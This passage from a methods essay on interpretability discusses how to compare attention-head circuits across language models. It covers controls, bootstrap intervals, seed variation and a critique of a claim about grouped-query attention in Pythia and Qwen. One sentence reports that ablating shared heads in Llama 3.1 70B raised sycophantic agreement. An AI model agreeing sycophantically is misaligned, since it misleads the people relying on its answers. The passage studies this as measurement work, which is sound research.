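| Phi-4 (14B) | 16 | +0.99 | −0.56 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51 | +4.60 | +0.17 | +0.03 |

In Mistral 7B, the shared heads appear to matter much more than a control set matched in number, but most of the difference disappears when the control is matched in norm. In Llama 3.3 70B, the shared heads stand out against both controls. A study that used only the weaker control, matched in number, would have overstated the result far more in Mistral than in Llama, which could distort a comparison between the two models.

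Pandey matches the norm of the weights, which is only a proxy for the size of the output. A head with large weights produces a small output if the values it collects are small. A more direct method would be to measure the average length of each head's output on the task prompts and choose controls from the same layer whose outputs are of similar length. A layer of eight heads may contain no such control, in which case the study should report that.

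### Held-out prompts and bootstrap intervals

The prompts used to choose heads should not share names or facts with the prompts used to measure them, so that a head tuned to particular words gains no advantage. Pandey used different trivia questions for the two tasks, and found that scores from two halves of the data correlated at 0.87 in Qwen2.5 32B. Even if two models had the same underlying pattern of scores, their measured scores would correlate at only about 0.87 if each model had this reliability.

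The bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the choice of prompts. The researcher draws prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the test set, then recalculates the effect. After a few thousand repetitions (Pandey uses 2,000), the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each prompt's scores with and without the intervention stay together, so differences in difficulty between prompts largely cancel out.

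The interval is especially useful when there seems to be no effect. In Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the outputs of 57 shared heads with their averages raised sycophantic agreement by 3.5 percentage points, with an interval from −10 to +17. Pandey attributes the lack of a clear effect to redundancy in large models, but the interval is also wide enough to include a 15-point increase.

Resampling prompts does not capture variation from the search for the heads or from the training seed. The search can find different heads each time it is run on the same model. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work by Méloux and colleagues in which repeated runs of an automated search produced substantially different circuits from the same data. Repeating the search several times in each model shows how large this variation is. Adding more prompts does not reduce the variation from the training seed.

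### A worked comparison

In this invented example, a researcher trains five models at each of two sizes, removes the same share of heads from each model, and measures how much the logit difference falls.

| Size | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| Large | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.65 |

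The difference between the means is 0.5, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60^2}{5}+\frac{0.65^2}{5}} \approx 0.40.$$

With ten runs in two groups, the 95% interval extends about 2.31 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from −0.4 to 1.4. The data are compatible with both no effect of size and a drop of more than half.

A researcher who had only the third run of each size would also find a difference of 0.5. If a bootstrap over prompts gave each effect a margin of ±0.1, the margin on the difference would be about ±0.14, which is well below 0.5 but applies only to those two models. Of the 25 ways to pair one small run with one large run, the effect is weaker in the large model in 18 and stronger in 7. With this much spread, the researcher would need about 25 runs of each size to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5.

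Some differences are far larger than the spread and take fewer runs to detect, so it is worth training a few extra small models first to measure the spread.

### When only one run exists

Training a second large model is usually out of the question. If several small models are available, their spread can serve as a rough yardstick. In the example, a single new run drawn from the same distribution as the small models should fall between about 0.7 and 4.3, with 95% probability:

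$$2.5 \pm 2.78 \times 0.60 \times \sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{5}}.$$

A single large model with an effect of 0.3 would therefore be evidence of a difference that seed alone does not explain, but one with an effect of 1.2 would not. This inference assumes that large models vary as much across seeds as small ones do, which the results on depth give some reason to doubt. If the large model was trained on different data, the comparison also cannot show that size caused the difference.

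Checkpoints from one run show how much a result varies over training, but they can't replace runs with different seeds, because they share a starting point and most of their training. In Xu's run with seed 42, accuracy on the code-word task was 0.982 at step 800, 0.843 at step 4,000 and 0.995 at step 10,000, so the choice of checkpoint alone can shift a baseline by 15 percentage points.

One run at each size, with no repeated runs of a similar model, can show only that these two models differ on these prompts. Comparisons between families have the same limit. *Pattern Selectivity* found that Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE depend on different kinds of head for the name task, but each is a single training run, and Xu acknowledges that another seed of the same model might depend on a different kind.

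## Deciding whether a difference is real, with a published claim worked through

The checks on architecture, readout, intervention and chance work best in a fixed order, because failing an early check makes the later results meaningless. For example, if a program removed single heads from one model and groups of heads from the other, even a careful estimate of the spread between training runs cannot make the comparison valid. The order also puts checks that take little work before those that take more.

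| | Check | What to do | Result that stops the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both models do the task | Measure accuracy and logit difference on the same prompts, with no intervention | One model is at chance or barely prefers the right answer |
| 2 | The intervention removes the same kind of unit | Find out from the code what each removal silences | One removal silences a single query head in one model and several in the other |
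| 3 | The difference survives a change of readout | Repeat with logit difference and with a readout that flattens elsewhere | The difference vanishes or reverses |
| 4 | It survives correction for head count | Plot damage against the share of query heads removed | The two curves coincide |
| 5 | It exceeds controls and seed spread | Remove random heads from the same layers, and compare several runs of one design | Random heads do similar damage, or runs of one design differ as much |
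| 6 | It appears in matched models | Compare models that differ in the suspected cause and in little else | The difference disappears |
| 7 | It predicts a new result | Write down what another intervention should do in each model, then run it | The prediction fails |

### The claim

In *Architecture, Not Scale* (May 2026), Venkatesh argues that how hard a model is to analyse depends more on its type of attention than on its parameter count. According to the paper, models with grouped-query attention have circuits that are "far more concentrated" than those of standard models of comparable size. If this is right, it is good news for interpretability, because most large models now share keys and values in some way.

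The study covers three Pythia models with standard attention (160M, 1.4B and 6.9B) and three Qwen2.5 models with grouped-query attention (0.5B, 1.5B and 7B). It tests indirect object identification, induction and factual recall. The factual prompts, such as "The capital of France is", come from 493 facts in ten domains. Each prompt has a one-token answer.

To measure concentration, Venkatesh removes heads one after another and counts how many removals it takes to eliminate 80% of the baseline logit difference. Pythia 1.4B takes 22 removals and Qwen2.5 1.5B takes 6. The paper also reports that, within the Qwen family, the factual recall circuit abruptly collapses to a single bottleneck above a certain size.

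The pairing of models has one real strength. Head dimension is 64 in both of the smallest models and 128 in the other four, so each Qwen model has heads of the same size as its Pythia counterpart. The difference between 22 and 6 therefore can't come from dividing the same work into smaller heads. (The paper's text and table disagree about Qwen2.5 0.5B, so the comparison of the two mid-sized models is the safer one to examine.)

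### Weak baselines

Pythia 160M fails the induction task, which leaves only two standard models for that comparison. The failure does not show that Pythia 160M has no induction heads. Venkatesh's own map of attention scores has one dominant head in layer 8 of the model, and Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in its circuit for the name task. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads back to the training examples that shaped them, also measured induction scores in this model and reports that some of its heads grew weaker while others grew stronger. Those changes would make no sense if the model had no induction to measure.

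The larger Pythia models succeed at the factual task, but by a small margin. An appendix gives results for two sets of facts, one chosen separately for each model and an easier one that the models share. The last column shows the strongest head's score divided by the mean logit gap. This assumes that the score is a fall in logit difference, as it is for the name task.

| Model | Facts | Mean logit gap | Layer of strongest head | Its score | Score as a share of the gap |
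|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Own | 1.006 | 12 | 0.903 | 90% |
| Pythia 1.4B | Shared | 1.202 | 23 | 0.552 | 46% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Own | 0.647 | 4 | 0.655 | 101% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Shared | 1.098 | 16 | 0.827 | 75% |

A logit difference of 0.647 means odds of less than 2:1 in favour of the right answer. A removal does 80% damage there if it lowers the logit difference by only 0.52. GPT-2 small starts at 3.56 on the name task, so the same criterion requires a fall of 2.85. A count based on 80% damage is therefore hard to compare between models unless they start from similar logit differences.

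The table is also evidence against the idea that only grouped-query models have a single-head bottleneck. In each Pythia model, one head is enough for 80% damage on at least one set of facts. This holds even if the scores are already shares of the gap, because 0.903 and 0.827 both exceed 0.8.

Damage exceeds 100% in one row here and elsewhere in the study, which means that the model gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one on average. Damage close to 100% is more ambiguous. The logit difference is then near zero, which can happen because the model has lost one ability or because its output has become noise.

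### What one removal silences

Whether the removals in the two families are comparable depends on whether the program silenced Qwen2.5's query heads one at a time or in the groups of six or seven that share a key-value head. Venkatesh's list of the strongest heads on the name task is a strong clue to which it did.

| Model | Query heads per layer | Query heads per key-value head | Five strongest heads (layer.head) |
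|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 1 | 8.9, 7.11, 3.3, 1.6, 11.3 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 16 | 1 | 12.8, 10.7, 0.2, 23.13, 15.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 1 | 16.30, 24.26, 27.30, 25.24, 23.18 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14 | 7 | 23.0, 23.1, 23.2, 23.3, 23.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12 | 6 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |

In Qwen2.5 1.5B, query heads 0 to 5 of a layer share one key-value head and query heads 6 to 11 share the other. Its five strongest heads all belong to the second group. In the other two Qwen models, the five strongest heads all belong to the group made up of heads 0 to 6. If the five strongest heads were chosen at random from one layer, they would all fall in one group 2.1% of the time in the 0.5B model, 1.5% in the 1.5B model and 0.09% in the 7B model. The chance of this happening in all three models is about 1 in 3.7 million.

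Shared keys and values could make the heads in a group behave alike, so the clustering alone is weak evidence about the program. But the heads also appear in numerical order, the order in which many sorting routines list heads with tied scores. The strongest heads for factual recall in the three Qwen models are numbers 7, 6 and 0, and each is the lowest-numbered head in its group. If every head in a group were equally likely to be the strongest, this would happen about once in 294 times.

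Such ties can arise from how the software stores values. Venkatesh credits TransformerLens, a library for inspecting and changing the activity inside language models. Its source code, published in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* (2026), normally keeps one value vector per key-value head and later copies it to consecutive query heads. A program that loops over 12 query heads but zeroes these shared values has to convert each query head's number into a key-value head number, so all six heads in a group get the same score. An optional setting calculates the values separately for each query head, so that zeroing one value affects only one query head.

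Venkatesh's explanation of the result settles most of the remaining doubt. The appendix states that "ablating one KV head ablates an entire row of query heads simultaneously", and that this concentrates the damage in one layer. The row is half of a layer's query heads in the 1.5B model and a quarter in the 7B model. This explanation attributes Qwen's need for fewer removals to the size of each removal, so it would hold even if the two families computed the answer in exactly the same way.

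The list for the 7B model fits less well because it starts with head 1, whereas exact ties in numerical order would start with head 0. Rounding or a different sorting routine could explain the difference, but confirming this would require the original program.

The size of the correction depends on how the six removals in Qwen2.5 1.5B fell:

| What the removals silenced | Query heads disabled | Share of the model's query heads |
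|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B: six single query heads | 6 | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B: one whole group | 6 | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B: two groups | 12 | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B: six groups | 36 | 10.7% |
| Pythia 1.4B: 22 single heads | 22 | 5.7% |

So the published count is compatible with a circuit a third as large as Pythia's or nearly twice as large, as a share of all heads. If heads were removed in the order of the list of strongest heads, the range is narrower. The first five would all be in one group, so the total would be 6 or 12 heads, and Qwen would still be the more concentrated model.

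The lower figure, 6, is hard to explain if each removal silences a whole group. Silencing a group that is already silent changes nothing, so damage could first pass 80% at the sixth removal only if that removal reached a new group, which would bring the total to 12. A total of 6 makes sense if the program ranked the heads by removing groups but then removed query heads one at a time, so that the sixth removal completed the group.

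Strictly, the inquiry stops at this check until someone repeats the Qwen experiments with single query heads. The later checks are still worth applying because a corrected experiment would have to pass them too.

### What the count measures

Even a correct count would not give the size of the circuit. The name task takes several steps in sequence, and breaking any essential step can eliminate the preference for the right name. The number of removals needed for 80% damage therefore reflects the step that uses the fewest heads. If a model used many heads for two of the steps and one head for the third, removing that one head would be enough.

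This matters for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B because their strongest heads are in the first layer. A first-layer head has only the original tokens as input, so it could detect that "John" occurs twice. It could not identify "Mary" as the name to copy, because that depends on the result of the duplicate detection. Most of the circuit must therefore be in later layers, even if removing a first-layer head does a lot of damage.

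### Other readouts

The induction results are evidence from a different readout. Venkatesh scores each query head by its induction attention without removing anything, so this readout cannot produce the ties described above. The high-scoring heads in Pythia are scattered, and their number grows as model size increases from 160M to 6.9B. Qwen2.5 7B has noticeably fewer of them than Pythia 6.9B.

The unit problem doesn't undermine this part of the claim, but the comparison is mostly visual. Qwen has 784 query heads and the other model has 1,024, so Qwen would have about a quarter fewer high-scoring heads even if the same share of heads scored high in both. An attention score also doesn't measure what the head writes. When *Mechanistic Data Attribution* replaced its full measure of induction with one based only on attention, its method became worse at finding the training examples that promote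 induction.

The attention scores also point to different layers than the removal test does. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the high scores cluster around layers 14 to 20, while the strongest heads in the removal test for the name task are all in layer 0. Both results can be right because the tasks differ. But "one concentrated layer" describes the removal result in Qwen better than it describes where Qwen's induction heads are.

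### Damage in the first layer

Removing part of layer 0 can ruin the input to every later layer. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted one layer at a time from GPT-2 and Pythia models and measured the effect on ordinary text. Deleting layer 0 severely damaged the models' predictions and left them highly uncertain about the next token, while deleting a middle layer did far less damage. Across their deletions and swaps of neighbouring layers, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy.

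*Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) describes a similar pattern for attention alone. Skipping attention from a bottom layer upwards severely damaged the models, while starting at a higher layer did much less harm, and none on some tasks. Both experiments remove more than one key-value head, but the group of six heads in Qwen2.5 1.5B is half the attention heads in its first layer.

Venkatesh's random controls are heads from the middle layers. Removing them does little harm, but that part of the model is robust, so we would expect this result whatever the strongest heads do. The relevant control for Qwen2.5 1.5B is the group of heads that shares the other key-value head in layer 0. The five strongest heads are all in one group, so removing the other group probably does somewhat less damage, but we need to know how much less to judge whether the first group has a special role. The 7B model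 is better suited to this test because its first layer has three other groups.

Yin and Steinhardt used a control that would work here. They chose a layer, removed a sample of its heads, and repeated this for different layers, which shows how much of the damage comes from the layer itself. If they needed to remove more heads than the layer contained, they removed all of its heads and took the rest from other layers.

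The choice of control can change the result. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) divides heads into communities that exchange information and measures how much removing a community reduces the benefit of having seen a sequence before. In Pythia 2.8B, one community contains 443 of the 1,024 heads, and removing it destroyed 97.1% of the benefit. Removing an equally large random set of the remaining heads destroyed 2.9%, while removing a random set matched by layer destroyed 90.5%. The layer-matched set is a poor control because half of it, 222 heads, belonged to the community. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads destroyed 97.1% of the benefit when the set was matched by layer and 63.5% when it was matched only by size, so removing a community there would have to destroy almost all of the benefit to stand out from the layer-matched control.

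A model can also need a component for every task without that component doing any task-specific work. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a model's weight matrices into smaller components and traces how they produce one prediction. In the attention output of layer 3, removing all the relevant components but one lowered the probability of the expected token only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the remaining one essentially destroyed performance, probably because it sets the typical size of the activations that later layers receive. A measure such as 80% damage would make this one component look like the whole circuit.

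Measuring the loss on ordinary text after each removal would reveal such a case. If removing the layer-0 group in Qwen raises that loss enormously, the group's effect on the name task is weak evidence of how the model picks a name.

### Chance differences between single runs

Each of the six models is a single training run, so the study cannot show how much the counts would vary with the seed. On the name task, the strongest heads are in the last layer of Qwen2.5 0.5B and in the first layer of the 1.5B and 7B models. Venkatesh attributes this to a phase transition between 0.5B and 1.5B. Seed variation could also explain it, because the selected heads differed about as much in position across Xu's six runs of one small design, which were all the same size.

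Only one model is below the supposed threshold and two are above it, so the results could reflect either a threshold or an unusual 0.5B model. The evidence for the factual-recall transition comes from the same three models.

The share of a behaviour that a few heads carry also varies widely between released models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that removing the five heads with the strongest induction attention eliminated 63.7% of the benefit in one model, 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. The GPT-2 results fit the idea that larger standard models spread induction over more heads or compensate better for lost ones. The variation across models also means that a difference between one Pythia model and one Qwen model has to be very large before it is evidence about a type of attention.

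### Two families, several differences

Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in more than key-value sharing. Qwen2.5's training data has up to 18 trillion tokens in many languages, while Pythia's has 300 billion in English. The families also use different tokenizers, and the factual prompts differ between models when each model gets its own facts. Venkatesh acknowledges that the geometry of the factual-recall circuit in Pythia depends on how hard the facts are. Changing the facts moved the strongest head by 11 layers in the 1.4B model and by 12 in the 6.9B model.

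Another difference affects first-layer removals. As Lad and colleagues explain, Pythia runs the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer in parallel, so the first feed-forward block receives only the current token. Qwen2.5 runs them in sequence. Removing attention in layer 0 therefore also changes the input to that layer's feed-forward block in Qwen2.5, but not in Pythia. Qwen would therefore be more sensitive to first-layer removals even if it had standard attention.

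A study with a fixed unit points away from a large effect of sharing. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, compared four models, each of which has 1,024 query heads in 32 layers. Llama 3 8B uses grouped-query attention. Llama 2 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B do not. (Among the Llama 2 models, *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) lists only the 70B version as using it.)

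Their experiment had three steps:

1. Rank the heads by activation patching. Copy one head's output from a prompt in which a random sequence repeats into a prompt in which it does not, and measure how much the probability of the next token in the sequence rises.
2. Replace the outputs of the top heads at every position with their averages over 1,024 ordinary documents.
3. Ask the model to copy a passage word for word.

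With the top 32 heads removed, Llama 2, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 began to paraphrase the passage. For example, Llama 2 changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest of the sentence. Feucht and colleagues attribute this to a second set of heads that copies the meaning of whole words and still works without the token-copying heads. Pythia's paraphrases were much poorer with 32 heads removed, and it copied more faithfully with only 16 removed.

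If grouped-query attention concentrated copying as much as the counts of 6 and 22 suggest, Llama 3 might have reached this stage with about 9 heads. The reported number was 32, the same as for two standard models, and the model that broke down most easily was a standard one. This evidence is limited because Feucht and colleagues chose 32 because it showed the effect well, and illustrated the effect with only a few passages. They did not look for the smallest sufficient number in each model, so Llama 3 could have started to paraphrase with fewer heads.

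*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It studied a model with multi-head latent attention, which derives the keys and values of all heads in a layer from one compressed vector. The study found five induction heads among 192 heads, all in layer 12. The paper suggests that the shared vector makes it efficient for induction heads to be in the same layer. That would be a real effect of sharing on what a model learns, but it remains a hypothesis because the study had no otherwise identical model with standard attention. The induction heads of Qwen2.5 1.5B are instead spread over about seven layers.

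### What survives

The best-supported finding is that silencing one key-value head in the first layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B or 7B badly damages performance on the name task, while the strongest single heads in Pythia are spread over many layers. Qwen2.5 7B also appears to have fewer heads with strong induction attention than Pythia 6.9B. If heads were removed in the order of the published ranking, reaching 80% damage takes about a quarter to half as many query heads in Qwen2.5 1.5B as in Pythia 1.4B.

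The evidence does not establish that the Qwen circuits are smaller, because the measure responds to the narrowest step and to general disruption. It also does not show that grouped-query attention is the cause. The claim that such models are easier to study is true in one limited sense. A researcher searching over key-value heads has 112 units to test in Qwen2.5 7B instead of 784, but each unit contains seven query heads that may serve different functions, so the result is less detailed.

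### Experiments that would settle it

A researcher can resolve the unit problem with existing models by zeroing the output of each of the 336 query heads in Qwen2.5 1.5B separately, just before the output projection, and repeating the cumulative removals on prompts that Pythia 1.4B also receives. If one or two heads in the layer-0 group cause most of the damage, the concentration holds for single heads. If the damage appears only when all six are removed, the published ranking mainly reflects the group.

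An equally simple reverse test is to remove heads from Pythia 1.4B in blocks of eight. Pythia has 16 heads per layer, so each removal silences half a layer, as removing one key-value head does in Qwen2.5 1.5B. If Pythia then also reaches 80% damage after a few removals, the contrast between the families comes largely from the unit of removal. The blocks in Pythia are arbitrary, so it would be better to test several random divisions than one.

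The explanation should then predict something new. Suppose the layer-0 group in Qwen detects repeated names. Silencing it should worsen performance on the name task but barely affect the completion of "The capital of France is", because nothing repeats in that prompt. If the group instead keeps the model's activity in its normal range, silencing it should worsen performance on both tasks, along with predictions on ordinary text. Replacing the group's output with its average would help distinguish these explanations, because the average preserves the output's typical size and direction.

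Finding out whether sharing itself concentrates circuits requires training models that differ only in the number of key-value heads. *Virtual Head Attention* (2026) shows that this is feasible. It compares several types of attention in models trained on 50 billion tokens each. These include two 1.7-billion-parameter models with 16 query heads per layer, one with 8 key-value heads and the other with 2. The model with 2 had an average accuracy one percentage point lower, so the two would probably pass the first check together. At 0.6 billion parameters, three repeated runs of the grouped-query design had an average accuracy of 50.00%, with a spread of 0.34 points. The study did not examine circuits, and a test of sharing would also need a model with 16 key-value heads, which is standard attention.

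Converting a standard model with the method of Ainslie and colleagues would take less compute. The method averages the keys and values of each group, then continues training for a small fraction of the original time. The converted model starts with its query heads in their original positions, so a researcher can follow each one. This would test whether sharing keys and values reorganises an existing circuit, but not how circuits form when a model shares them from the start.

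In either design, the researcher should remove single query heads and repeat the training with several seeds. A difference as large as 22 versus 6 would need fewer runs than a small one, unless the counts vary by a similar amount between seeds.

### Patterns of results and verdicts

In this table, "real change" means that the models compute the behaviour differently, and "artefact" means that the measurement or the division into heads produced the difference.

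| Pattern of results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| One model cannot do the task | Undecided about mechanism, though the difference in ability may be real |
| Removals silence single heads in one model and groups in the other | Undecided until both use the same unit |
| The difference disappears when both models lose single query heads | Artefact of the unit |
| Probability or accuracy differs, but the fall in logit difference is the same | Artefact of the readout |
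| Head counts differ, but damage is the same at equal shares of heads removed | Artefact of head count |
| Random heads from the same layers do as much damage as the listed heads | Undecided, since the damage may be general |
| The difference exceeds the controls, but there is one training run of each design | Undecided about size or architecture, though these two models may really differ |
| The difference is no larger than that between seeds of one design | Undecided, with no evidence of an effect of size or architecture |
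| The difference passes checks 1 to 5 but disappears in models matched on everything except the suspected cause | Real change, with a different cause |
| The difference appears in matched models across seeds, but a predicted intervention fails | Real change, with a wrong or incomplete explanation |
| The difference appears in matched models across seeds, and a new intervention gives the predicted result | Real change, with good evidence for the cause |
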